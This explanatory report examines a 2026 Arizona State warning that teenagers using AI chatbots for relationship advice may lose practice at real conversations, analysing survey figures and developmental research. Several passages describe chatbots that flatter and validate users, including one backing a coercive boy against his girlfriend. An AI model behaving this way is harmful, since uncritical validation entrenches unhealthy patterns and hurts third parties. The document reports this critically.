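# Teenagers, AI chatbots and learning to handle relationships

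## What did the researchers warn of in June 2026?

In June 2026 psychologists at Arizona State University warned that teenagers who rely on AI chatbots for questions about friends, family and romance may skip the conversations in which people usually learn to get along with each other. Their article appeared in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, and the education news site EducationHQ gives its title as *How interactional AI may alter adolescent relational learning and mental health*. The psychologists acknowledged that chatbots help some teenagers, and they did not want to discourage AI use altogether.

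A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation. The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. An AI companion is a chatbot that its makers design, or its users treat, as a friend, confidant or partner. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) classes Replika and Character.AI as companions rather than general-purpose chatbots, partly because their makers build them to detect and respond to a user's emotional state.

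That is a sensible way to sort products, but it works less well for sorting what teenagers do, because a fifteen-year-old can also tell ChatGPT about a breakup. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) describes a young person who gets homework help, rehearses a talk with a friend and looks for comfort in a single thread, and warns that a general chatbot can become a companion in private. The Arizona State researchers seem to take the same view. The university's account of their article, ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, lists ChatGPT, Replika, Claude and Character.AI together. So the warning also covers teenagers who have never opened a companion app, despite the word "companionship" in the headline.

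### The authors and the youth board

Thao Ha, the lead author, is an associate professor of psychology who directs the university's @HEART Lab and studies how teenagers' romantic relationships develop. She wrote the article with doctoral student Jennifer Figueroa, postdoctoral researcher Taren McGray, and two high-school students from Tucson, Jessica Ramirez and Susana Ortega. The students, aged 16 and 17, sit on a youth advisory board.

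Teenagers met with the researchers and described how they and their peers ask AI about personal and often sensitive relationship problems. ASU News drew most of its examples from what they told the team. Ortega said she had not expected so many others to share her concerns, chiefly that AI was replacing human connection. These accounts are useful for understanding how teenagers use AI this way, but they are weak evidence of how common the worry is, since teenagers who choose to talk with a relationships lab may well think about relationships more than most. ASU News did not report how many attended or how the researchers found them.

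Ha and McGray had earlier written a call to action in the same journal on digital intimate partner violence, which means using technology to pressure, monitor or harm someone in a romantic relationship. In an interview about that piece, ASU News' *ASU professor confronts a hidden global crisis* (2025), Ha said the need for clear protections grows more urgent as more teenagers form emotional or even romantic connections with chatbots. This background helps explain why the June article includes dating violence among the harms.

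### The argument

The warning starts from Ha's view that adolescence is a crucial period for learning to regulate emotion, resolve conflict, see another person's perspective and set boundaries, and that teenagers typically learn these things through emotionally charged interactions with peers, partners and family. She described this process in *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*, a March 2026 panel discussion from the Center for the Developing Adolescent. For years her team has filmed teenage couples talking about jealousy. One partner sets a rule about whom the other may talk to, and the other gives in or protests. Ha said that through many small exchanges like this, both partners develop ways of responding that they carry through life.

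A chatbot can now take over some of those exchanges. The authors see two risks in that.

One risk the researchers warned of is relational displacement, in which a teenager talks to AI instead of people. A teenager who avoids a difficult talk with a friend, parent or partner loses a chance to get better at such talks. The researchers regard these skills as protection against depression, anxiety and loneliness. The teenagers said that some of their peers go to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, and that others ask it for homework help when they might have messaged a classmate.

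The homework example applies the idea of displacement very broadly. The teenager loses a small, dull reason to get in touch with someone, but isn't avoiding a painful conversation. The researchers presumably think friendships need such reasons. If that counts as displacement, so does a great deal of ordinary chatbot use, including use that no teenager would describe as emotional.

The argument with a partner is a more relevant example, but it is ambiguous. A girl who asks a chatbot whether she was right to be angry may then talk to her boyfriend, perhaps more calmly. Or she may take the chatbot's agreement as settling the question and never raise it with him. Only in the second case has the AI conversation replaced a human one. A count of teenagers who ask chatbots about their relationships includes both cases without separating them, and most of the researchers' evidence consisted of such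 counts.

The other risk they warned of is maladaptive relational learning, in which teenagers form unrealistic or unhealthy expectations of people through talking with AI. ASU News describes two ways this could happen. Chatbots reply at once and tend to validate whatever the user says, so a teenager may start to expect the same from friends and partners, who are sometimes busy and sometimes disagree. A chatbot may also confirm a fixed, unhealthy idea about relationships that a teenager already holds. Ortega said of the chatbot that "it's programmed to like you." She argued that someone a program always satisfies gets no experience with obstacles.

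Over time, the researchers say, this could entrench unhealthy patterns and leave young people more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems. On the March panel, Ha had described how it could lead to violence. In Ha's example, a boy who is slightly coercive, or who wants a bit more control over what his girlfriend does, describes the situation to a chatbot, and the chatbot backs him up. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's published account, Ha calls the result a classic coercive cycle, of the kind that leads to partner violence online and in person. The girlfriend may be harmed even if she has never used a chatbot.

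Displacement and maladaptive learning can occur separately, though the researchers present them together. A teenager might talk to friends as much as ever and still pick up odd expectations from a flattering chatbot. Another might see less of people because of a blunt, sensible chatbot that teaches nothing false. A remedy for one problem may therefore do little for the other. A less agreeable chatbot would help with expectations, but if it also gives better advice, it could draw teenagers away from their friends more than a flattering one would.

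### Benefits and recommendations

The researchers accept that AI can bring meaningful benefits, especially to teenagers who face barriers to the usual sources of support. ASU News lists those who live in rural areas, have a disability, are LGBTQIA+ or have little access to counselling. One teenager told the researchers that AI is "cheaper than a therapist" and makes information available to people who may not seek support. The researchers also think a chatbot could prompt a teenager to reflect and then direct them back towards other people, if its designers take adolescent development into account.

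On the panel, Ha made this side of the case more strongly than the university's summary does, saying that AI can be a lifesaver for some young people. She works with public schools in Arizona, where she sees hardly any teaching of social and emotional skills, and she said a teenager with no secure support may get really good answers from a chatbot. But she also said that teenagers who are struggling with their mental health and feel unseen or unheard might become dependent on AI very quickly. These will often be the same lonely teenagers who have the most to gain from a patient listener, and they may also be harmed the most if they settle for a chatbot. Ha concluded that researchers need to find out whom AI helps, why, and in which contexts.

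Given this mixed picture, the authors call for long-term research on what talking with AI does to teenagers as they grow up. They also want policymakers, schools and communities to pay for counselling and for lessons about relationships, and to give young people places where they can talk about relationships openly. Most of these proposals would be worthwhile even without chatbots, so a school that teaches conflict resolution, for example, loses little if the warning about AI turns out to be wrong.

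The teenagers were more critical of regulation than the adults were. They told the researchers that current approaches, such as age verification, are ineffective and do not reflect their needs. One said of AI that "there is almost no way not to use it anymore". If that is right, advice to use AI deliberately or in moderation would be hard for teenagers to follow.

### An argument, with no measured effect

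The ASU News headline ends with "study shows", but the article describes an argument rather than an experiment or a new survey. The researchers cite existing surveys, in which 64% of American teenagers use this kind of AI, 42% report using chatbots for friendship-related purposes and 19% for romantic relationships. They also draw on developmental research about how teenagers learn from one another, and report what teenagers told them. ASU News doesn't describe them comparing the relationship skills of teenagers who use chatbots with those of teenagers who don't, or measuring anyone's skills before and after chatbot use.

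The surveys suggest that many teenagers are in a position to be affected, the developmental research makes it plausible that lost practice would matter, and the meetings show that some teenagers recognise substitution in themselves or their friends. None of these sources establishes that using a chatbot takes away enough practice to leave teenagers worse at dealing with people. The researchers infer that it could from what they know about adolescence. They word the warning cautiously, using "may alter" in the title and writing that avoiding hard conversations "may limit" the chance to learn.

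There is a decent case for publishing such an argument before the data exist. Ha complains that the technology is developing faster than scientists can keep up with. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon who sat on the March panel with her, said a research project usually takes six or seven years from idea to outcome, while AI products change from month to month. Much of the evidence on adolescents and AI comes from surveys and short studies, and Neugnot-Cerioli similarly argues that waiting for long-term results would leave a gap during the years of fastest adoption.

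Allen also gave social media as a reason for caution. The public has largely decided that it harms young people's mental health, and Australia has restricted it for under-16s, yet researchers in the field generally say that the picture is unclear and that they still lack the data to answer the most important questions. A plausible worry can come to be accepted as fact in the same way. By September 2026, when the term "relational displacement" was about three months old, *Teens turn to AI chatbots for advice, experts warn of risks* (Blaser, 2026) was presenting it to readers of the Arizona Daily Star as one of the risks of taking mental health questions to a chatbot.

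### Ha's 18-month study

Ha is also leading a study that could supply some of the missing evidence. It is called CIELO, short for "Cultivating Interpersonal Connections and Educational engagement in youth's Lives and Online Interactions", according to the @HEART Lab's *Our Studies*. The National Institute of Mental Health, a US government agency, funds it, and Ohio State's *Brinberg co-investigator on $3.6M NIH grant* (2024) puts the award at $3.6 million. The team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners to follow for 18 months.

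According to the CIELO Study, each teenager fills in a 40-minute survey every three months for a year and another at 18 months. For one week of every month for a year, they also answer a short daily survey. The NIH RePORTER grant summary, *Bidirectional effects between adolescent digital dating abuse dynamics and mental health*, describes two more measures that depend less on memory and candour. Teenagers upload screenshots of their exchanges with their partners, which the researchers code, and software estimates their mood from the text they type on their phones.

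This approach is valuable because it follows the same people closely. A one-time survey might find that unhappy teenagers use chatbots more, but it couldn't show whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first. With daily reports, researchers could see whether a teenager turns to a chatbot after a fight with a partner and whether the couple then talk it through. The reports still wouldn't prove that the chatbot affected whether they talked, because teenagers choose when to use one, and those who do so after a fight may differ from those who don't.

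It is also unclear how much CIELO will cover chatbots. The grant summary describes a study of digital dating abuse between partners, and of whether abuse leads to mental health problems, the problems lead to abuse, or both. The summary doesn't mention chatbots, and neither do the study's stated aims, which concern texts, social media and how teenagers use their phones to communicate. ASU News introduces CIELO as a way to understand how digital technologies are reshaping young minds, which sounds like a study of AI because the article is about AI. The team could add questions about AI, and Ha said on the panel that researchers could observe teenagers working through boundaries and love with an AI, much as she has observed couples, if they can get the data.

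The CIELO Study's *Frequently Asked Questions* also restricts the study to Arizona teenagers aged 13 to 17 who have been in a relationship for more than a month and see their partner in person regularly. These rules suit research on couples, but they exclude teenagers without a partner, including the isolated ones the authors expect to benefit most, and those whose only romance is with an AI companion. At best, CIELO could show how chatbots affect relationships that teenagers already have, and that will take time. The lab planned to start collecting data in autumn 2025 and was still recruiting when the article came out, so a couple who joined in June 2026 would complete their last survey in December 2027.

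## How many teenagers ask chatbots about friends, family and romance?

Nearly two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots. Far fewer discuss personal matters with them, with estimates ranging from about one in eight to more than four in ten, depending on whom researchers asked and how they worded the question.

Much of the confusion comes from merging four things: using a chatbot at all, asking one for personal advice, treating one as a friend, and having a romance with one. The Arizona State warning is mainly about teenagers who ask for advice on the people in their lives. But none of the three figures that ASU News quoted alongside it measures requests for advice. The 64% figure is for any use of a chatbot, the 42% is for friendship with one, and the 19% is for romance.

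### Any use

The 64% comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, online from 25 September to 9 October 2025. About three in ten of the teenagers used a chatbot every day. The most common uses were impersonal: 57% of the teenagers had searched for information with a chatbot, 54% had got help with schoolwork and 47% had used one for fun.

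The sample is strong. The polling firm Ipsos recruits its panel at random, now by postal address, and supplies internet access to households that lack it. The margin of error is plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. But Ipsos reached the teenagers through their parents, and the results cover only those who live with a parent, so they exclude teenagers who have left home after a family breakdown. Teenagers who answer with a parent in the room may also not admit to asking a chatbot about that parent. Both problems would make personal use look rarer than it is.

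Some teenagers have a reason to keep quiet, since only 18% of the parents were comfortable with their child getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 58% were not. Parents also underestimated how many teenagers used chatbots at all, with 51% saying their teenager did and another 28% unsure.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children and media, got somewhat higher figures half a year later. For its report *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026. Among those aged 13 to 15, 71% had used a chatbot, as had 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The gap with Pew may reflect growth over the winter or differences between the two surveys. The report's headline figure, 86%, is less useful here because it covers AI of every kind, including the summaries above Google's search results, which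 a child can use without having a conversation.

### Asking for personal advice

When Pew asked teenagers to choose from a list of things they had ever used a chatbot for, 12% chose emotional support or advice and 16% chose casual conversation. These are shares of all teenagers, including those who don't use chatbots. Among those who do, roughly one in five had used one for support or advice.

Pew's 12% probably misses some of the ordinary questions that worry the Arizona State researchers, because the word "emotional" could put teenagers off choosing the item. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to answer a friend's angry message, for example, has asked for advice but may not think of it as emotional support.

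McClain and colleagues found that 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. They also found that boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same things. However, *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, reports more personal, social and emotional uses among boys and daily users. It is based on a late 2025 survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in the three countries.

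In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, 37% of children who use AI had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", and 40% had used it to practise conversations or social skills. That is about 32% and 34% of all children aged 9 to 17, including those who don't use AI. Among all 16- and 17-year-olds, the group with the highest use, about 44% had discussed feelings or problems with AI.

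That is more than three times Pew's 12%, and six months of growth seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The wording is broader, since a personal problem can be as serious as a breakup or as minor as a bad haircut. Common Sense Media also asked "How often do you use AI for...?" and offered answers that went down to less than once a month. A teenager who did it once last summer could easily choose that answer, but might skip the item on a plain list of uses because it didn't really seem to apply.

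The frequencies support this reading. Most of the 37% did it rarely. Only 13% of AI users, or about 11% of all the children, discussed feelings or personal problems at least weekly, and 5% of AI users did so daily. Pew's question may have mainly captured teenagers who do this habitually, while Common Sense Media's also captured those who had tried it. The habitual group matters much more to the worry about lost practice.

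Common Sense Media also asked children whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems. Most (56%) chose a trusted adult, 32% chose a friend and only 5% chose a chatbot, although a large minority had discussed such things with AI. Among children who found it hard to make friends, 48% had done so, compared with 31% of those who made friends easily. A one-time survey can't show whether the difficulty or the AI use came first.

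Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have measured change over time in a narrower group, young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots. They reported in a 2026 paper in JAMA Pediatrics that the share who do so had risen from about one in eight to one in five in a year. Only some of that advice is about relationships. RAND's count includes a teenager who asks for help because they can't sleep before exams, but probably not one who asks whether to forgive a cousin. The researchers also found that 63.3% of those who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody about it, so parents' and friends' estimates are a poor guide to how common this is.

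### Treating a chatbot as a friend

In 2025 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers about AI companions. According to The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025), more than seven in ten had used one at least once and more than half used them regularly.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile with Pew's finding, a few months later, that 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind, of which companions are only one. Unless one of the samples was very unrepresentative, many of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey must have interpreted "companion" broadly. The Star goes further and reports that more than half of teenagers regularly "confide" in companions, but someone can use Character.AI every week to role-play with a cartoon villain without confiding anything.

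One in three of the teenagers used AI companions for role-play, romantic interaction, emotional support, friendship or practising conversation. This figure combines all of those uses, so it would include both a boy who practises asking for a date and a boy who regards the chatbot as his girlfriend. About half of the teenagers considered the programs tools rather than friends.

The market has also changed since then. In a later presentation, Michael Robb, the survey's lead author, describes Character.AI as the most popular companion platform among teenagers and notes that it banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. He also lists companions that Meta has built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Teenagers can therefore no longer use the products behind the 2025 figures in quite the same way, and a survey today that asked only about dedicated companion apps would miss the companions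 inside apps teenagers already have.

The largest recent survey comes from the polling company Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the exact sample as 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, though some reports say it was more than 16,000. Gallup carried out the survey between 28 May and 21 August 2026 and released the results on 17 November. The social media company Pinterest also seems to have been involved, since Gallup's results page is titled *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*.

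Gallup found that 82% had used AI for information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The drop from 68% to 33% illustrates how different advice and companionship are, although the 68% covers advice of every kind, including which laptop to buy. The meaning of the 33% is also unclear because the wording varies in the coverage. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) first writes that a third "had an AI companion" and later that a third used AI as one. The first wording suggests a lasting relationship, while the second could describe an idle chat. Antipov uses the milder sense, describing it as friendly conversation.

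Of these young people, 93% reported a strong in-person friendship. Ratings of relationships with AI companions varied a lot by country. Nearly half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Gallup cautioned against comparing these ratings with those for human friendships, because people may expect different things of each.

The 33% is probably too high for American teenagers. The sample includes people up to age 22, and Gault reports that young people in the United States, Canada and Britain showed the least interest in AI, with 20% using it daily compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Those who used AI as a companion were also lonelier on average. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

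### "They or a friend of theirs"

The 42% and 19% figures that ASU News quoted come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit that works on civil rights and technology. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) presents CDT's surveys of teachers, parents and students on AI in schools. The student survey asked 1,030 pupils in grades 9 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 18, about the 2024–25 school year.

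According to a chart in the report, 42% of students say "they or a friend of theirs" had a back-and-forth conversation with AI for mental health support. The share was also 42% for conversations with AI as a friend or companion and for those used to escape from real life. It was 19% for a romantic relationship.

CDT's 19% is the share of students who said that they or a friend had had a romance with AI, so the share who had one themselves could be far smaller. If one girl in a class of ten has a chatbot boyfriend and has told two friends in the class, all three can truthfully answer yes. The survey would then show 30%, although only 10% of the class had such a romance.

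The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) disclosed this in its press release, *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, which introduces its list of results with the words "students (or a friend of theirs)". But the release's subtitle says "someone they know", which includes many more people. NPR also used the wider phrase in a story that Michigan Public carried as *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, and the rest of the headline adds those who know such a person. In that story, Elizabeth Laird, who co-wrote the report, described students as reporting things like "I know someone who considers AI to be a friend".

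Other outlets dropped the qualifier. The news site Futurism wrote that 42% of high schoolers "said they used AI as a friend", or for mental health support or escape. ASU News, in its account of the June article, also gave both numbers as the share of teenagers who had done these things themselves. It described the 42% as use for purposes related to friendship, which a reader could easily take to mean asking a chatbot about a friend, when CDT had asked about having the chatbot as a friend.

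The CDT figure closest to the subject of the warning, the 43% of students who supposedly ask AI for relationship advice, has the same problem. According to The Up and Up's *Nearly half of high schoolers have had a relationship with AI*, these students answered that "they or someone they know" had sought such advice. The figure shows that many students are familiar with the practice, but it is only an upper limit on the share who have done it themselves.

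Some students may also have been guessing when they answered about their friends. Among those who reported few or no uses of AI in their classes, 9% said that they or a friend had had a romance with AI, compared with 32% of those who reported many uses. Laird and colleagues treat this as a link between AI in schools and risk to students, and it could be one. But students who see AI everywhere may also be more likely to assume that their friends are involved with it, and students who agree with one survey item tend to agree with the next.

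### How 12% and 42% can both be right

Pew's figure for emotional support or advice is 12%, and CDT's for mental health support is 42%. Most of the gap could be because CDT also counted use by respondents' friends. The two surveys covered similar topics and overlapping ages, and were less than a year apart.

Suppose 12% of students have sought support from a chatbot, each student has three friends in mind, and users are spread randomly among groups of friends. Each person then has an 88% chance of not having done it, so the chance that neither a student nor any of the three friends has done it is 0.88⁴, or about 60%. The other 40% of students can truthfully answer yes when asked whether they or a friend has done it. With four friends in mind, the figure rises to 47%. A true share of 12% would therefore produce a figure near 42% if students have three or four close friends in mind.

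Real friendships complicate this calculation, mostly in ways that make the gap harder to explain. Friends tend to resemble each other, so users will cluster in the same circles, and fewer students outside those circles will have a friend who is a user. Secrecy matters even more. If RAND's 63.3% holds here, students would hear about little more than a third of what their friends do, and they would need to have about nine friends in mind, rather than three or four, to reach 42%. Some teenagers do count nine people as friends, but it seems likely that the share of students who had sought support themselves, in CDT's sense, was somewhat above 12%, and that some students were guessing about their friends.

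CDT's 42% for a friend or companion is even harder to compare with Pew's 12%, because it concerns a different activity. Someone can get advice from a chatbot without regarding it as a friend, or chat with one for company without asking for advice. Pew didn't ask about friendship, and its closest item was casual conversation, at 16%. Pew's and CDT's figures could therefore both be exactly right even if no teenager had told a friend about using a chatbot.

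By the same arithmetic, a 19% yes to CDT's question would mean that roughly 5% of students have had a romantic relationship with AI, if each student had three friends in mind and users were spread randomly among students. The estimate would be higher if users tend to be friends with each other or keep these relationships secret, and lower if students guess loosely about their friends. I would use the 5% only to show that one in five is very probably too high.

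### Asking about a particular quarrel

None of these surveys measures well how often teenagers ask a chatbot about a particular quarrel or relationship, which is the behaviour that worries the Arizona State researchers. In an example from CBS News, a school friend of Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old in Arkansas, relied on an AI companion whenever he had something serious to discuss with his girlfriend. The friend eventually had the chatbot write the message ending their two-year relationship.

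That boy's answers to these surveys are hard to predict. On Pew's list, he might have chosen emotional support or advice, or he might have thought of the chatbot as help with writing and chosen nothing personal. He could have told Common Sense Media that he discussed personal problems with AI, practised conversations with it, or both. In CDT's survey, he might have said no to having AI as a friend and to a romance with it, since his romance was with a girl. Yet he is a clearer case of what Ha fears than a teenager who flirts with a fictional character for fun.

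One gap in these surveys is what teenagers ask about. Pew's category of emotional support, RAND's of mental health advice and Common Sense Media's of personal problems can all include an argument with a parent. But none of their figures separates family, friends and partners from one another, or separates relationship problems from worries that involve nobody else. CDT's 43% is specifically about relationships, but it counts the student and other people together.

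The other gap is frequency, which matters more. Suppose two girls each argue with someone about once a week. One has asked a chatbot about a single argument in the past year, while the other asks about every argument and often takes it no further. Both count as having "ever" asked, but only the second has lost much practice. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what share of a teenager's quarrels she takes to a chatbot, not just how many teenagers have asked. Common Sense Media's scale from daily to less than once a month is a start, but a girl who asks monthly might have one quarrel a month or thirty.

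Survey questions about relationships would be more useful if they asked about a specific event. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on an annual survey of young people's online habits that did something similar. It found that many turn to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. A survey about relationships could ask each teenager about their last argument with a friend, parent or partner, including whether they took it to a chatbot and whether they went on to talk to the other person. The answers would show whether teenagers seek a chatbot's advice before talking to the other person or instead of doing so.

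## How do teenagers learn to handle relationships, and what could a chatbot replace?

Studies that follow teenagers into adulthood show that those with close friends tend to have happier romantic relationships and slightly fewer symptoms of depression later. The studies don't show that these benefits come from practice at quarrelling, but the Arizona State warning about lost practice depends on that being at least partly true.

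### Arguing with parents

Teenagers argue with their parents mostly about responsibilities, independence and school, according to *The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features*. In these arguments they tend to press for what they want rather than try to keep the peace. Frequent conflict is associated with worse relationships, but arguing also helps parents and teenagers come to treat each other more as equals.

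How a teenager argues may matter too. Psychologist Joseph Allen's lab at the University of Virginia asked 13-year-olds to record a summary of a disagreement with their mothers, usually one they had never settled. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Teenagers talking back?*, the researchers played the recording to the mother and then filmed the two of them discussing it for eight minutes. Teenagers who spoke with confidence and gave reasons were more likely to report three years later that they had refused drugs or alcohol. For Allen, arguing well meant persuading with reasons rather than with pressure, whining or insults (UPI, 2011).

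This fits the Arizona State argument, since a skill that teenagers used with their mothers seemed to help them with their friends. But a mother who hears her son out may also do other things that keep him away from drugs. Teenagers can pick up bad habits at home too. *Learning from the past* examines how parents who fight aggressively may pass the habit on to their children, who repeat it in their romantic relationships. A teenager from such a home might lose little by arguing less with their parents.

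### Quarrels and closeness between friends

A friend can end the relationship in a way that a parent usually can't, so teenagers have to learn to disagree without driving the friend away. *Adolescent peer struggles predict accelerated epigenetic aging in midlife* describes a task that Allen's team uses to observe this. Two 13-year-old friends imagine that twelve people are stranded on Mars and that the ship home has room for seven. Each friend chooses seven people alone, and then the two try to agree on a list. The researchers score how well each friend argues for a choice and how warm and cooperative they are. A teenager who gives in at once would score poorly on arguing, and one who bullies the friend into agreeing would score poorly on warmth.

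*Adolescent Peer Relationship Qualities as Predictors of Long-Term Romantic Life Satisfaction* (Allen et al., 2019) followed 165 people from age 13 to 30. They tended to be more satisfied with their romantic lives at 27 to 30 if they had expected good things of their peers and could assert themselves at 13, were socially competent in general at 15 and 16, and could keep close friends from 16 to 18. Their looks and how much they had dated as teenagers did not predict their later satisfaction.

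Allen, Pettit and colleagues followed 184 pupils from one American middle school from age 13 to 30 (*A social-development model of the evolution of depressive symptoms*, 2022). Each year from 13 to 17, a close friend rated how good the teenager was at having close friendships, and their mother rated it once, when they were 16. Together, these ratings explained 7% of the variation in depressive symptoms at ages 27 to 30, beyond what gender, family income and teenage depressive symptoms explained.

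The effect is modest, but notable after more than a decade. With the other measures equal, a teenager whose mother's rating was one standard deviation (a clear step) higher scored about one point lower on a 21-item depression questionnaire as an adult. The average score was about five.

But the ratings are weak evidence about how teenagers handle quarrels. The questions covered things like whether the teenager had "a close friend they share secrets with", and Allen and colleagues accept that the ratings captured the quality of close friendships more than broader social skills. Mothers' and friends' ratings were also almost unrelated, so they probably measured different things. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about a girl who confides in a chatbot and ends up with no close friend than about one who avoids an occasional argument with a friend she keeps.

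*Personality Effects on Romantic Relationship Quality through Friendship Quality* cites a study in which teenagers who resolved conflicts well with friends at 16 had more committed and less hostile romances as young adults. The paper describes the effects in this and similar studies as weak to moderate.

Being good with friends has drawbacks too. In an earlier study of 184 teenagers, *The Adolescent Relational Dialectic and the Peer Roots of Adult Social Functioning* (Allen, Chango and Szwedo, 2014), those whom peers liked as companions had better relationships at 23 but also drank more. Those who resisted their peers' influence stayed out of trouble but found it harder to form strong friendships as adults.

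### First romances

Ha has studied teenage couples for about 20 years. For *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?* (2013), Ha, Overbeek and colleagues recruited 80 Dutch couples with an average age of 15 and a half. Each partner chose a sore subject from a list that included jealousy, lateness, money, disliking each other's friends and kissing someone else. The couple discussed each subject on camera, and after four minutes a knock on the door signalled that they had 30 seconds left to settle it. Trained observers coded each partner's emotions second by second.

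Neither resolving conflicts well nor cheering up quickly afterwards predicted which couples would stay together longer, though the researchers had expected both to. By the last check, three years on, 85% of the couples had split up. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a weak effect. Staying together is also a poor test of skill at 15, when a sensible couple may have good reasons to part.

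According to the Center for the Developing Adolescent, Ha said at the March 2026 panel that her team's data show that the way teenagers learn to resolve conflict and set boundaries has a huge effect on their later relationships and mental health. This claim is much stronger than the 2013 paper supports. In 2018, Ha said in Arizona State University's *Not just a summer fling* that the idea of early romances carrying forward into marriage "is just starting to be tested".

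Allen doubts that teenagers learn much about relationships from romance. In the University of Virginia's *Having a Teen ‘Bestie’ Can Predict Satisfaction in Adult Romantic Relationships*, he calls teenage romances very unstable and says that friendships are a better place to practise intimacy and working through differences. His data don't settle the question, however, because they mainly concern how much teenagers dated, and a teenager could date several people without learning anything from it. Ha instead studies how partners treat each other.

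Teenagers could also learn bad habits from their relationships. *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?* explains how two people can train each other to fight badly. If an insult makes a girl back down, her boyfriend learns that insults work, and she learns that giving in ends the argument. Each repetition strengthens both habits, so the couple gets worse at handling conflict.

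### Did the friendships make the difference?

These researchers could not randomly assign teenagers good or bad friends. An even temper could make someone easy to like at 13 and easy to live with at 28, even if they learned nothing from friendship. Allen and colleagues accounted for earlier depression, anxiety and behaviour problems, but acknowledge that an unmeasured trait or circumstance could have caused both the poor friendships and the later symptoms.

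It can also be unclear which of two linked things causes the other. *Linking Parent–Child and Peer Relationship Quality to Empathy in Adolescence*, which pools many studies, found a correlation of 0.29 between empathy and the quality of relationships with peers, and 0.18 for relationships with parents. Friends may teach empathy, or empathetic teenagers may be better at making friends.

Allen's team has since reported, in *Pathways from adolescent close friendship struggles to adult negative affectivity*, that teenagers who struggled with close friendships had more negative emotions up to age 32. But the team's papers draw on one long-running group of fewer than 200 people, so if that group is unusual, the findings could all be wrong in the same way.

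Marabel‐Whitburn, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tried harder to isolate cause and effect in a larger study, *The association between parent–child and peer relationship quality in adolescence*, which used data on 1,117 Australians and 1,512 Dutch people. They described the randomised experiment they would ideally have run, then analysed the data to mimic it as closely as possible, adjusting for temperament, mental health, substance use and other possible shared causes.

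People who reported good friendships at ages 10 to 14 rated their relationships with partners slightly higher at ages 19 to 28. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations in Australia and 0.07 in the Netherlands, but both estimates were uncertain enough that there may be no effect. For good relationships with parents, the differences were 0.12 and 0.11. People who had both gave the highest ratings, 0.19 and 0.13 standard deviations above those who had neither.

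These differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Australian with good early friendships would have a happier relationship than a randomly chosen one without them about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The study may understate the effect of adolescence as a whole, since it measured friendships only once and before most teenage romances begin. Still, it gives little reason to think that a few missed conversations would change anyone's adult life.

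Another study suggests that skills may need some teaching before they carry over into later relationships. *Testing an intergenerational cascade model of adolescent family and individual functioning* (Fosco, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2026) followed 396 people from about age 12 until they had children. They came from a trial that randomly assigned some American school districts to receive prevention programmes for pupils and families. Among those who received the programmes, teenagers who were better at solving social problems were later better at solving problems with their partners. Because the teenagers' skill was not randomly assigned, a shared cause could still explain part of the link.

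Together, the studies make it plausible that close friendships do teenagers some good, and that learning to disagree is part of the benefit. A chatbot that gradually replaced a teenager's friendships would be a serious concern. The evidence that skipping individual quarrels does harm is much weaker.

### When talking to friends makes things worse

Talking to friends about a problem doesn't always help. The psychologist Amanda Rose developed the idea of co-rumination, in which two people talk about a problem over and over, speculate about it and dwell on how bad it feels. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of friends who keep returning to a slight, such as not being invited to a party. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* summarises research in which co-rumination predicted closer friendships but also more depression and anxiety later.

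In *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, Malamut and Andrews (2026) separated talking about problems from dwelling on them together (co-rumination). They asked 579 Finnish pupils, aged 14 on average, which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with, and how those conversations went. About 22% named nobody. Pupils who named more classmates had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression (a standardised coefficient of −0.12, where 0 means no link). Those who co-ruminated more had more symptoms (0.22) but also closer friendships (0.20). The pupils rated both their conversations and their symptoms, so unhappy pupils may have remembered their conversations as gloomier. They may also have had more to dwell on.

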